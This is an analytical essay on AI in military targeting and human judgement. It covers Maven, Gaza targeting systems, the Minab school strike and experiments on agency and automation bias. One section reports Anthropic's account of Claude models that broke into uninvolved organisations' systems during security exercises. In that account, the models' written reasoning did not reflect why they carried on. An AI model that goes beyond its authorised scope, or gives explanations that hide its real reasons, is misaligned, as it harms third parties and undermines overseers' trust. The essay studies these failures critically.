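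Mission command deliberately hands interpretation and initiative to subordinates, and nobody thinks that a good captain makes the colonel's judgement worthless. The argument here does not count against that practice, because when the colonel leaves a choice to the captain, a person still makes it. If the captain finds families sheltering at the ford, he or she can be appalled, and may have to explain the next day what happened to them. When the colonel leaves the choice to a machine, no human judgement replaces the colonel's. This matters far more for a choice about whom to fire on than for a choice between two tracks, which is roughly where Davidovic draws the line.

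### Writing the intent in beforehand

Another approach puts human judgement into the system before it sets out. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that asking a person to approve each strike comes too late, because by then software has positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They say that asking for approval at every earlier step would make the system too slow, so they would translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape everything the system does.

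The model uses an idea from signal processing. It represents the agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and the rules of engagement, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens some parts of the spectrum and weakens others, as the sliders on a stereo adjust bass and treble. The result, S(f), is what the system does. At the river, "get the column across" would be a low-frequency goal that the weights preserve, and swerving to avoid a shell hole would be a high-frequency reaction that they allow when the danger justifies it. The article doesn't report a test of the model, and the spectrum alone doesn't show how to turn a sentence such as "don't lose half the company to save ten minutes" into a weight.

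The usual objection to schemes like this is that an intent written beforehand is a rule rather than an understanding, and a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Commanders state their intent because they can't think of every case. The spectrum model has a further problem because it assumes that purposes change slowly. It would cope well with the ruined bridge, where only the means changed and the purpose stayed the same. But if the town surrendered to the enemy at midnight, the purpose would disappear at once, and a system that gives heavy weight to slow-changing purposes to keep the mission going would keep sending the column towards a town the enemy now held.

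In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) call for compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds and for logs that others can audit. They also set out five levels of autonomy, and acknowledge that at the higher levels judgement moves into design and policy, with less deliberation at the moment of action. A checkpoint would help in the case of the surrendered town if somebody had made a change in control of the town one of the thresholds, and if the system could reach a person by radio.

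The colonel's order to the captain was also written beforehand, but it didn't work as a mere rule because the captain reinterpreted it at the broken bridge. An agent built on a language model can do something similar by interpreting the order in light of what it has just found. The objection therefore applies much more to weights and thresholds than to orders in plain language. Plain language brings a different problem, because someone has to check whether the machine interprets it correctly.

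### Testing whether a machine has understood

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a direct test. A panel of military operators writes realistic instructions, including orders to change or call off a mission. The agent receives each instruction both in normal conditions and in conditions manipulated by an adversary, and is scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its interpretation matches what the operators meant. This would catch plain misreadings. It would help less at the river, because the colonel had no view about fords until one was needed, and a panel of colonels might well disagree about how much risk to take in crossing.

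In an August 2026 paper, Richard and colleagues doubt that established testing methods can support broad claims about such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and examined the assumptions behind each one. Many practices rely on testers being able to decide in advance what information the system will receive. Testers can't do this when an agent chooses its own sources, so the ability that gives the agent a share in the commander's decision also makes it harder to test.

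Their example is an agent that maintains the picture of the sea around a group of ships. It works out for itself where the picture has gaps, then queries the radar, aircraft or submarine sensors that it rates most likely to fill them. If it fails to recognise a gap, nobody looks for the missing information, and the commander sees a picture that appears complete. The agent's choice of sources also makes it hard to test. If testers add fog and the agent responds by querying different ships, they can't easily tell whether the fog or the new sources caused any change in its results. At the river, an agent that never sent a drone upstream would truthfully report that it had found no crossing, and the colonel might call off the relief of the town as a result.

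In another of their examples, an agent reorders priorities across several levels of command. An outside observer can't tell whether it was responding to new intelligence, which is the initiative mission command requires, or had misread the commander's intent and so failed to carry out the order. Intent can also get lost when an agent splits a job among other agents. One may produce a sound supply plan and another a sound plan of attack, but with different assumptions about where the troops are.

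Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how the systems work and from published descriptions of testing. They ran no tests themselves, and some armed forces may have better, secret methods. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims if certain methods mature. For example, testers might show that an agent is reliable within a defined role, that its results vary only within limits from run to run, or that software blocks certain actions before they happen.

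These claims are mostly about rules, which is awkward for anyone who hopes machines will act on intent. An army can check that a vehicle never exceeds its 5 per cent limit much more easily than it can check that the vehicle can detect when the limit no longer makes sense. But software that strictly enforced the limit would have left the wounded soldier beside the fallen tree. Commanders will have to decide for each limit whether they want a machine that can break it, and they should base that decision on the consequences of an error, which could range from a late arrival to a strike on a protected building.

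### An instruction pursued against its purpose

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. They kept strictly to the exercise and didn't try to hide what they were doing. However, the exercise was meant to measure their abilities without hurting anyone, and they pursued it into the systems of organisations that had no part in it.

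None of the instructions listed which systems the models could enter. A human expert would probably not have needed such a list, because staying out of strangers' computers is part of what Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent. Roth would expect anyone acting on another person's decision to reconsider it once carrying it out became clearly unreasonable, and the models mostly failed to do so.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it shouldn't have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. Its researchers reran the models from particular moments in the records, changing the evidence each model saw. One model's behaviour changed little until the evidence that the systems were real was unmistakable, so believing it was in a simulation can't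 have been its main reason for carrying on. Another model attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third had originally stopped without being told to when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

The exercises were unusual because they called for an attack and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. Newer models also did better in a simulation of the worst incident, taking seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the model involved, although Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world. Still, military operations also call for attacks, and an agent that gives a sensible explanation for its choice of target may have chosen it for some other reason.

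The same method could show why the machine took the ford. Testers could rerun the night with infantry in the column instead of lorries, or with refugees on the road saying that the town had surrendered, and see whether the machine's choices changed as they should. Nobody can do this with a captain, because he can't face the same night again without remembering the first. But an agent that keeps its memories between operations will have changed since the test, even if its software has not, so the colonel would need to know how long ago the test took place.

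## Where do data-driven systems already make the judgement that counts?

The officer in the operations room is invented, but American forces have used AI to help find real targets since 2017. Outsiders know most about the Maven Smart System, which the US software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where military staff can plan strikes.

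The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to recognise people and vehicles in drone video and other imagery. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts how Google, the first technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests about its part in targeting, and Palantir replaced it. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven had reached full operational capability. This means the system is complete and ready for use, but it does not mean that anyone has established how commanders will use it.

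### From sensor to strike

Armed forces divide targeting into steps, which they name and number differently. A simplified version has eight.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Store and sort what sensors gather | Choose which places and subjects get attention |
| Fusion | Put video, satellite images and text on one map | Write and update the records on known sites |
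| Nomination | Mark objects and points of interest | Propose a target, from these marks or from the records |
| Ranking | Put candidates in order and suggest weapons | Set the priorities and change the order if they disagree |
| Checking | Compare the target with lists and draft a legal case | Confirm that the target is what the file says it is |
| Approval | Display the finished proposal | Authorise the strike or refuse it |
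| Strike | Guide the missile to its coordinates | Launch it |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Work out what the strike hit |

An early step settles the outcome if no later step checks it against new evidence. Suppose an old record lists a building as a barracks. The software shows and ranks it as a barracks, a lawyer considers whether the army may attack a barracks, and a commander approves an attack on a barracks. The lawyer and the commander may both do their jobs well, but neither has checked whether the building is a barracks.

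For the same reason, adding more checks may not help much. If four people each examine a building with their own evidence, and each misses a mistake one time in five, all four will miss it only once in 625 cases. But if they all rely on the same record, they will all miss the mistake whenever that record is wrong.

People still make important choices before software uses the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the Pentagon's records on foreign military sites, has to decide what to watch. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. Records on Iranian naval bases were therefore more likely to go out of date, whatever software later used them.

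Software does more in the middle steps. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in the war to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Air Force Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times described a narrower role, reporting that Claude helps Maven identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

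Air Force Times also cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Software has improved a great deal since then, so Maven is probably more accurate now. The figures also don't apply to a building that staff take from a list, because nobody needs to recognise it.

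Officials describe approval as a human task. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, which DefenseScoop reported in March 2026, he said that AI could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. People had spent some of that time examining the evidence.

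### A thousand targets in a day

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and the total reached 13,000 within a month.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. An officer may have had longer than that for each, because many officers work at once and planners normally prepare the first day's targets well in advance. But someone still has to check them all. If a proper check takes an hour, 1,000 targets need 125 people working eight hours each. Software that prepares a strike plan in minutes doesn't reduce this figure unless it also does the checking.

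Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He said the systems don't address whether more strikes will win the war, and that leaders have confused that question with speed and scale. If he is right, the software influenced strategy as well as individual strikes by making one way of fighting so much easier, even though no one used it to choose a strategy.

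### Early use in Syria and Somalia

Maven had influenced strikes long before the war with Iran. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

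A survivor named Barakat later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on.

The software correctly identified a vehicle. The fatal mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat, and by this account the commander made that judgement. But without the software, nobody would have had to judge the vehicle. The operations-room software similarly drew attention to one building out of twelve.

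The military rarely reveals which strikes involve Maven. According to Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian casualties, the first public statement linking Maven to particular strikes came in early 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said its algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq. Those strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

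Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, looks at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase that American special forces were using. Its models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and he found no evidence for the claim that Maven had made targeting more accurate or less harmful.

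A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the software was to blame for the rise in civilian deaths in Somalia, though The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests it was. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and strikes became more frequent. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each strike is no more dangerous than before. Outsiders also can't separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't. The comparison is better evidence against the claim that AI has already made strikes safer, since that claim requires an improvement and the public record of Somalia doesn't show one.

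### Israeli systems in Gaza

The strongest reported case of software making the judgement that counts comes from Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in *+972 Magazine*, relying on anonymous intelligence officers. The Gospel proposed buildings to attack. Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked about 37,000 as suspects.

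Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine every target independently.

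The two accounts disagree more about what the analysts did than about the software. An analyst can treat a database's score as one clue among many or as the answer. If the checks were as short as Abraham's sources said, the score determined who became a target, because confirming that a person is male can't reveal that he is the wrong man. If analysts did examine each case independently, they made the judgement that counted. The army's rule requires independent examination but doesn't show whether it took place, so the rule is compatible with both accounts.

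### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

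On the morning of 28 February, the school learned that war had begun, and staff started calling parents to collect their children. According to accounts Airwars (2026) gathered from families, many had half an hour's notice or less before the first missile hit. A second followed soon after. Boys were taught on the lower floor and girls on the upper. Photographs show only a few walls still standing.

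Reported deaths from the Minab school strike range from just over 150 to more than 180. Iranian officials first gave 168, and the Minab prosecutor reduced this to 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The lower figures are more reliable because investigators compiled them from names.

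In September 2026, a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 reported on the strike. Its investigators interviewed 73 people for the whole report and used satellite images, video and weapons analysis. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission concluded that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school and that a second strike soon after hit the upper floor, where children had moved. Other accounts report three hits.

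The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the base. This helps in working out who or what made the mistake, because a missile that hits the building it was aimed at points to an error in a step before the strike rather than in the strike itself.

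The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It said American forces had failed to update the school's entry in their targeting databases or to confirm that the building was a military objective. It called this "more than mere negligence", because in its view they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, as Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports. (Whether any individual is legally liable is a further question.)

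The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In May, Cooper had told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). The UN mission found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes. Even if Cooper was right about the site, the building could still have been just a school.

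### How the school became a target

The Pentagon had still not published its own investigation in late October, so almost everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent (2026). In May, Cooper promised to release the results, according to the Miami Herald.

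Within two weeks of the strike, officials were blaming old data. According to Just Security, the DIA's records still coded the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used those records to produce coordinates for the strike without checking them against current images. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that investigators at that stage didn't fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command.

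Anyone who had looked for newer evidence could have found it. Just Security notes that the school had visible markings and had had an online presence for years. But in March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggested that reviewers had little reason to look, because nothing in their outdated information would have made them doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

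Later reports weaken this excuse. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder reports that an analyst had written a note identifying the site as a school, but the note didn't reach the people choosing targets. It links this failure to flaws in the DIA's databases and delays in replacing them.

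In September, Bloomberg reported on the unpublished review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg listed the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The cuts included the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, and staff relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. Erfan's title presents AI as the main cause, although he lists it as only one of four.

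Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is the most direct claim about the software's part, and it could mean at least two things. Maven might have wrongly identified the building as military from images, or it might have passed on a mistake people had already made, by taking the building from the DIA's records and ranking it highly because naval bases were a priority. The reports about old records fit the second reading better, but no public document rules out the first.

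It is also unknown whether a language model handled the file, who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, and whether they saw the warnings or only their staff did. In July a group of senators wrote to the Pentagon about its procedures for validating targets, how well its databases work together, and whether it had enough trained targeting staff. They complained in the letter that Congress had still not received the findings (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

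### A human decision that nobody in the room made

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He didn't claim to have seen the investigation. He is probably right, since American procedures require a person to approve strikes and no one has reported that anyone skipped that step. But a person's formal approval doesn't show whose judgement settled the matter.

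If the reports are accurate, the person who approved the strike on Minab didn't make the judgement that counted, because a recent photograph or an internet search would have shown the mistake and the strike still went ahead.

If the reports about the DIA's records are correct, an analyst had classified the building as military, perhaps before the wall went up, when it really was inside the base, and that old classification determined what happened in 2026. So a person, rather than software, probably made the judgement that counted, but that person was judging a different situation and did not know that a missile would depend on it.

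The case also complicates the idea of data-driven immediacy, because the information about the building was roughly ten years old even though Maven could put it on an officer's screen within seconds. Clausewitz's generals knew how many days a messenger had been riding, but an officer watching a constantly updated display can easily assume that everything on it is current.

Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon, not AI, is to blame for the strike. She points to earlier disasters, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another strike in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces have evidently attacked the wrong people without Maven. The officials who told CNN about Minab also said the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation.

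But software can make an old failure worse without causing it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can also amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Suppose that one record in 500 is dangerously out of date. A headquarters that strikes 50 targets a day will use such a record about once every ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 will use about two a day. The second headquarters needs 20 times as much checking, even though its records are no worse. If it has also cut its checking staff, it will probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

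This also reconciles the reports that blame humans with the ones that blame overreliance on AI. Overreliance is human behaviour, and it includes commanders' decisions about staffing and pace as well as an officer's trust in a screen. Psychologists have tested that trust in experiments, but no experiment can show how strong it was at Central Command on 28 February. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September concluded that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

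### What Central Command changed

In June, Cooper sent his commanders a memo about protecting civilians, calling the law of armed conflict "the source of our legitimacy". His spokesman told Breaking Defense (2026) that it was a general reminder. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The details of the new procedures aren't public.

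More AI could help prevent another strike like the one on the school in Minab, which officials partly blame on too much reliance on AI. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. Such a check might well have caught the school, because it would use evidence independent of the DIA's records and, unlike a tired analyst, could examine all 1,000 targets on the first day.

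Software that checks targets would still need someone to act on the result. If CNN's sources are right, the software at Minab had already produced warnings, and people in a hurry went ahead without acting on them. Central Command could require a named officer to answer each warning before a strike can go ahead, but this would slow the campaign when there were many warnings. The requirement also wouldn't help when the software produces no warning. A school that opened last month may not be on any public map, and an officer who sees that the software has verified the target has one less reason to ask for a new photograph.

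## What do experiments show about people who give orders or approve recommendations?

The officer in the operations room receives a recommendation and then gives an order, and psychologists have mostly studied these two steps separately. Some have looked at what people feel when they order someone else to cause harm, and others at how readily people accept a machine's advice. Nearly all their participants were volunteers who repeated a simple task many times, but the results give some idea of the mistakes the officer might make.

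### Measuring the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its effects. Asking people about it directly doesn't work very well, because they know which answers make them look good. Many psychologists therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding, which *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) explains. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap between the two. People judge the gap as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

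Caspar and colleagues wanted to know what happens to this feeling when one person orders another to cause pain. It might pass to the person who gives the order, a possibility they call "socially optimistic". In the "socially pessimistic" alternative, nobody has the feeling, because nobody both chooses the act and carries it out.

Thirty-six women took part in groups of three, taking turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent had two keys. One gave the victim a painful electric shock on the hand and earned the agent five cents, and the other did neither. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent and the commander each estimated the delay. For 60 trials the agent chose freely while the commander watched. For another 60 the commander stood beside the agent and told her each time whether to give a shock, and both earned five cents for each shock.

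| Role | Who chose | Who pressed the key | Average estimate of the gap | Responsibility the person reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, free | Agent | Agent | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent, under orders | Commander | Agent | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | Commander | Agent | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, watching | Agent | Agent | 475 ms | Not reported |

The true gap averaged 500 milliseconds in every row. Agents' estimates were 50 milliseconds longer under orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Commanders' estimates hardly changed, and a statistical test favoured no difference. On this measure, ordering a shock felt much like watching someone else decide to give one. Yet commanders said they felt almost as responsible as free agents did. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders gave the answer they thought they should give.

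The commanders had only spoken, though, while the agents had moved a finger, and movement might affect the sense of agency more than rank does. In a second experiment, with 33 women, the commander pressed a key to put an instruction on the agent's screen, then estimated the time between her key press and the tone. She wore headphones so that she couldn't hear the agent's key. In one version of the task the agent had to obey, and in another she could ignore the instruction. In a third she had to obey, but a computer had replaced the commander's choice with a random one.

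Agents again gave shorter estimates when they were free (372 milliseconds) than when they had to obey (413, or 411 when the instructions were random). Commanders' estimates, corrected for the true gap, didn't differ reliably between the three versions. But commanders rated their responsibility at 90 per cent when the agent had to obey, 64 per cent when the computer scrambled their choice, and 42 per cent when the agent could ignore them.

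The number of shocks is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29. In the second they chose fewer as commanders, 31 compared with 36. Caspar and colleagues suggest that free agents in the second experiment gave more shocks because the victim couldn't tell who had decided. If so, anonymity made people harsher, which is a reason to record who decided on a strike and not only who approved it.

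The participants were students with small sums at stake, and the person they hurt had agreed to it and would soon have a turn at hurting them. Caspar and colleagues note that swapping roles may itself have made everyone feel less responsible, but an officer doesn't swap roles with the people in a targeted building.

### Passing on an order, and giving one to a robot

An officer who approves a proposal unchanged is in some ways like Pigeau and McCann's platoon commander, who passes on an order without adding anything to it. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, compared people who only passed on orders with people who chose their own. Participants pressed a button to order whether a victim would receive a shock, and watched the victim's hand on a video screen. In one condition they made the decision and another person carried it out. In another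 they made the decision and a robot carried it out. In the third they passed on the experimenter's decision to another person.

The 48 participants rated their responsibility at 86 per cent when they commanded a robot, 76 per cent when they commanded a person, and 56 per cent when they only passed on an order. Their estimates of the gap didn't differ between the three roles, but only 28 people gave usable estimates. Because nobody in this experiment delivered a shock personally for comparison, the sense of agency could have been equally weak or equally strong in all three roles.

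Caspar and colleagues also recorded brain activity while participants watched the shocks. One signal that responds to other people's pain was stronger when a robot delivered the shock than when a person did. The researchers suggest that people can shift responsibility onto another human but not so easily onto a robot. The evidence is modest because two later signals didn't differ clearly between the two. A companion study with a brain scanner found no difference between the three roles, but its 23 usable participants were enough to detect only large differences. Participants who gave or passed on orders showed less activity in some areas linked with empathy than people in an earlier study who had pressed the shock key themselves.

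If the ratings carry over to armies, a commander who sends a drone might feel more responsible than one who sends a pilot. We can't infer much about decision support from this, because the robot only carried out orders. The software in the operations room makes its recommendation before the officer decides, just as the experimenter gave instructions before the intermediaries acted. The officer may therefore feel more like an intermediary, although the intermediaries were following a person's instructions and the officer is free to reject the recommendation.

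Thirteen of the 48 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed at least once as intermediaries, ten of them to spare the victim. But participants still sent more shocks as intermediaries, about 27 or 28 out of 60, than when they could choose, about 22.

### Soldiers and officers in training

Officers might react differently from students, since armies train them to answer for what they do. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues tested this in Belgium with a similar shock task in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). Their first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students, all men. As in the earlier work, civilians gave shorter estimates when they were free to choose than when they were under orders. The cadets' estimates were about the same in both conditions, and when free to choose they gave longer estimates than the civilians. The results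 did not differ according to whether orders came from a scientist in ordinary clothes or an army officer in uniform.

The second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets who had trained for about five years and become lieutenants, and 27 privates. The first-year cadets and the privates showed no difference in their sense of agency between choosing and obeying. The senior cadets did show a difference, much like the civilians in the first study. Caspar and colleagues conclude that life in a hierarchy may weaken the sense of agency, and that training people to be accountable may restore it.

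This is encouraging for armies, but the second half of the conclusion is weakly supported. When they were free to choose, the seniors gave reliably shorter estimates than the privates, but not than the first-year cadets, who are the natural comparison for testing the effect of officer training. Seniors and privates also differed in education, since the seniors had master's degrees. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not follow the same people over five years. They did check whether cadets with a weak sense of agency tended to drop out, which could make the seniors' sense of agency look stronger even if training had no effect. They found that the cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

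In both studies, the participants either chose for themselves or obeyed orders. None of them commanded anyone, so the results are about how it feels for an officer to act, and giving an order could feel different.

### Feeling like the author and being the author

Psychologists disagree about whether intentional binding measures agency. Two findings suggest that it does. The effect weakens when a movement is involuntary, and in the 2022 experiment, people who gave longer estimates as commanders also ordered more shocks (a correlation of 0.44). Critics such as Marc Buehner argue that the effect comes from causation in general. Buehner found that people also give shorter estimates when a machine presses the key, so a short estimate might show only that someone thinks one event caused another.

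Causation alone doesn't easily explain why agents gave longer estimates under orders, since their key press caused the tone either way. But it fits the commanders' results in the first experiment fairly well. They judged the gap between someone else's key press and the tone, and that part of the chain was the same whether they had given an order or just watched. The second experiment is better evidence for the pessimistic view because commanders judged the gap between their own key press and the tone. However, that gap included the agent's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable. Caspar and colleagues doubt that this hid an effect, because other researchers have found binding at gaps of up to four seconds.

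Commanders' time estimates also did not match their own ratings of responsibility. The ratings fell from 90 to 42 per cent when agents could ignore them, while the time estimates stayed about the same. The ratings followed the facts quite closely, because a commander whose agent may ignore her has less influence over the shock. The time estimates did not reflect this. This counts against the explanation, which Caspar and colleagues partly adopt, that the ratings were socially acceptable answers rather than sincere ones.

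Neither measure reliably shows who decided the outcome. In the first experiment, the commander who gave orders decided whether the victim felt pain and the other commander only watched, yet their time estimates differed by two milliseconds. People can also feel responsible for outcomes they did not affect. Commanders still rated their responsibility at 64 per cent when the computer replaced their choices with random ones. An officer could likewise feel in charge of a strike when the software had left only one real option.

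Oimann and Salatino (2025), a philosopher and a psychologist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, discuss what such findings mean for commanders who use autonomous weapons (weapons that choose targets). They ran no new experiment, and they treat decision support as a related case. They worry that if neither commanders nor subordinates feel agency, holding the commander responsible will clash with how everyone involved experiences the situation. But they don't think this clash rules out holding commanders responsible, since armies already do so for the actions of human subordinates, where the sense of agency seems to be weakened too.

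Onlookers have fewer doubts about assigning responsibility. Oimann and Salatino describe a survey by Kneer and Christen, who asked people in the United States, Germany and Japan about a war crime committed either by a human pilot or by an autonomous system. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases, while Americans and Germans held the commander more responsible when the system did it. Even then, the commander got less blame than the human pilot did, so only part of the pilot's share moved to the commander. Participants also blamed the machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a survey in the same three countries in which participants gave a team of a human and a robot about as much responsibility as a team of two humans. These are the opinions of people reading a story, and they would be a poor guide to what an officer feels or knows.

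### Accepting a machine's advice

People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept the output too readily, leads them to act on bad advice and to do nothing when the machine fails to raise an alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Armed forces have sometimes relied too much on automated systems and sometimes wrongly rejected their output. In 2003, errors in how the Patriot air defence system automatically identified aircraft, and a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew,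 under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. In most of the real rounds, they then got a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested.

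People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion, and more often when the adviser was described favourably. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a sign that people who know a little about AI overestimate their knowledge.

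The fall at the top of the scale is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one with "extensive testing and training". An officer who can't read drone video is in the same position, and telling that officer to be less trusting won't improve the decisions.

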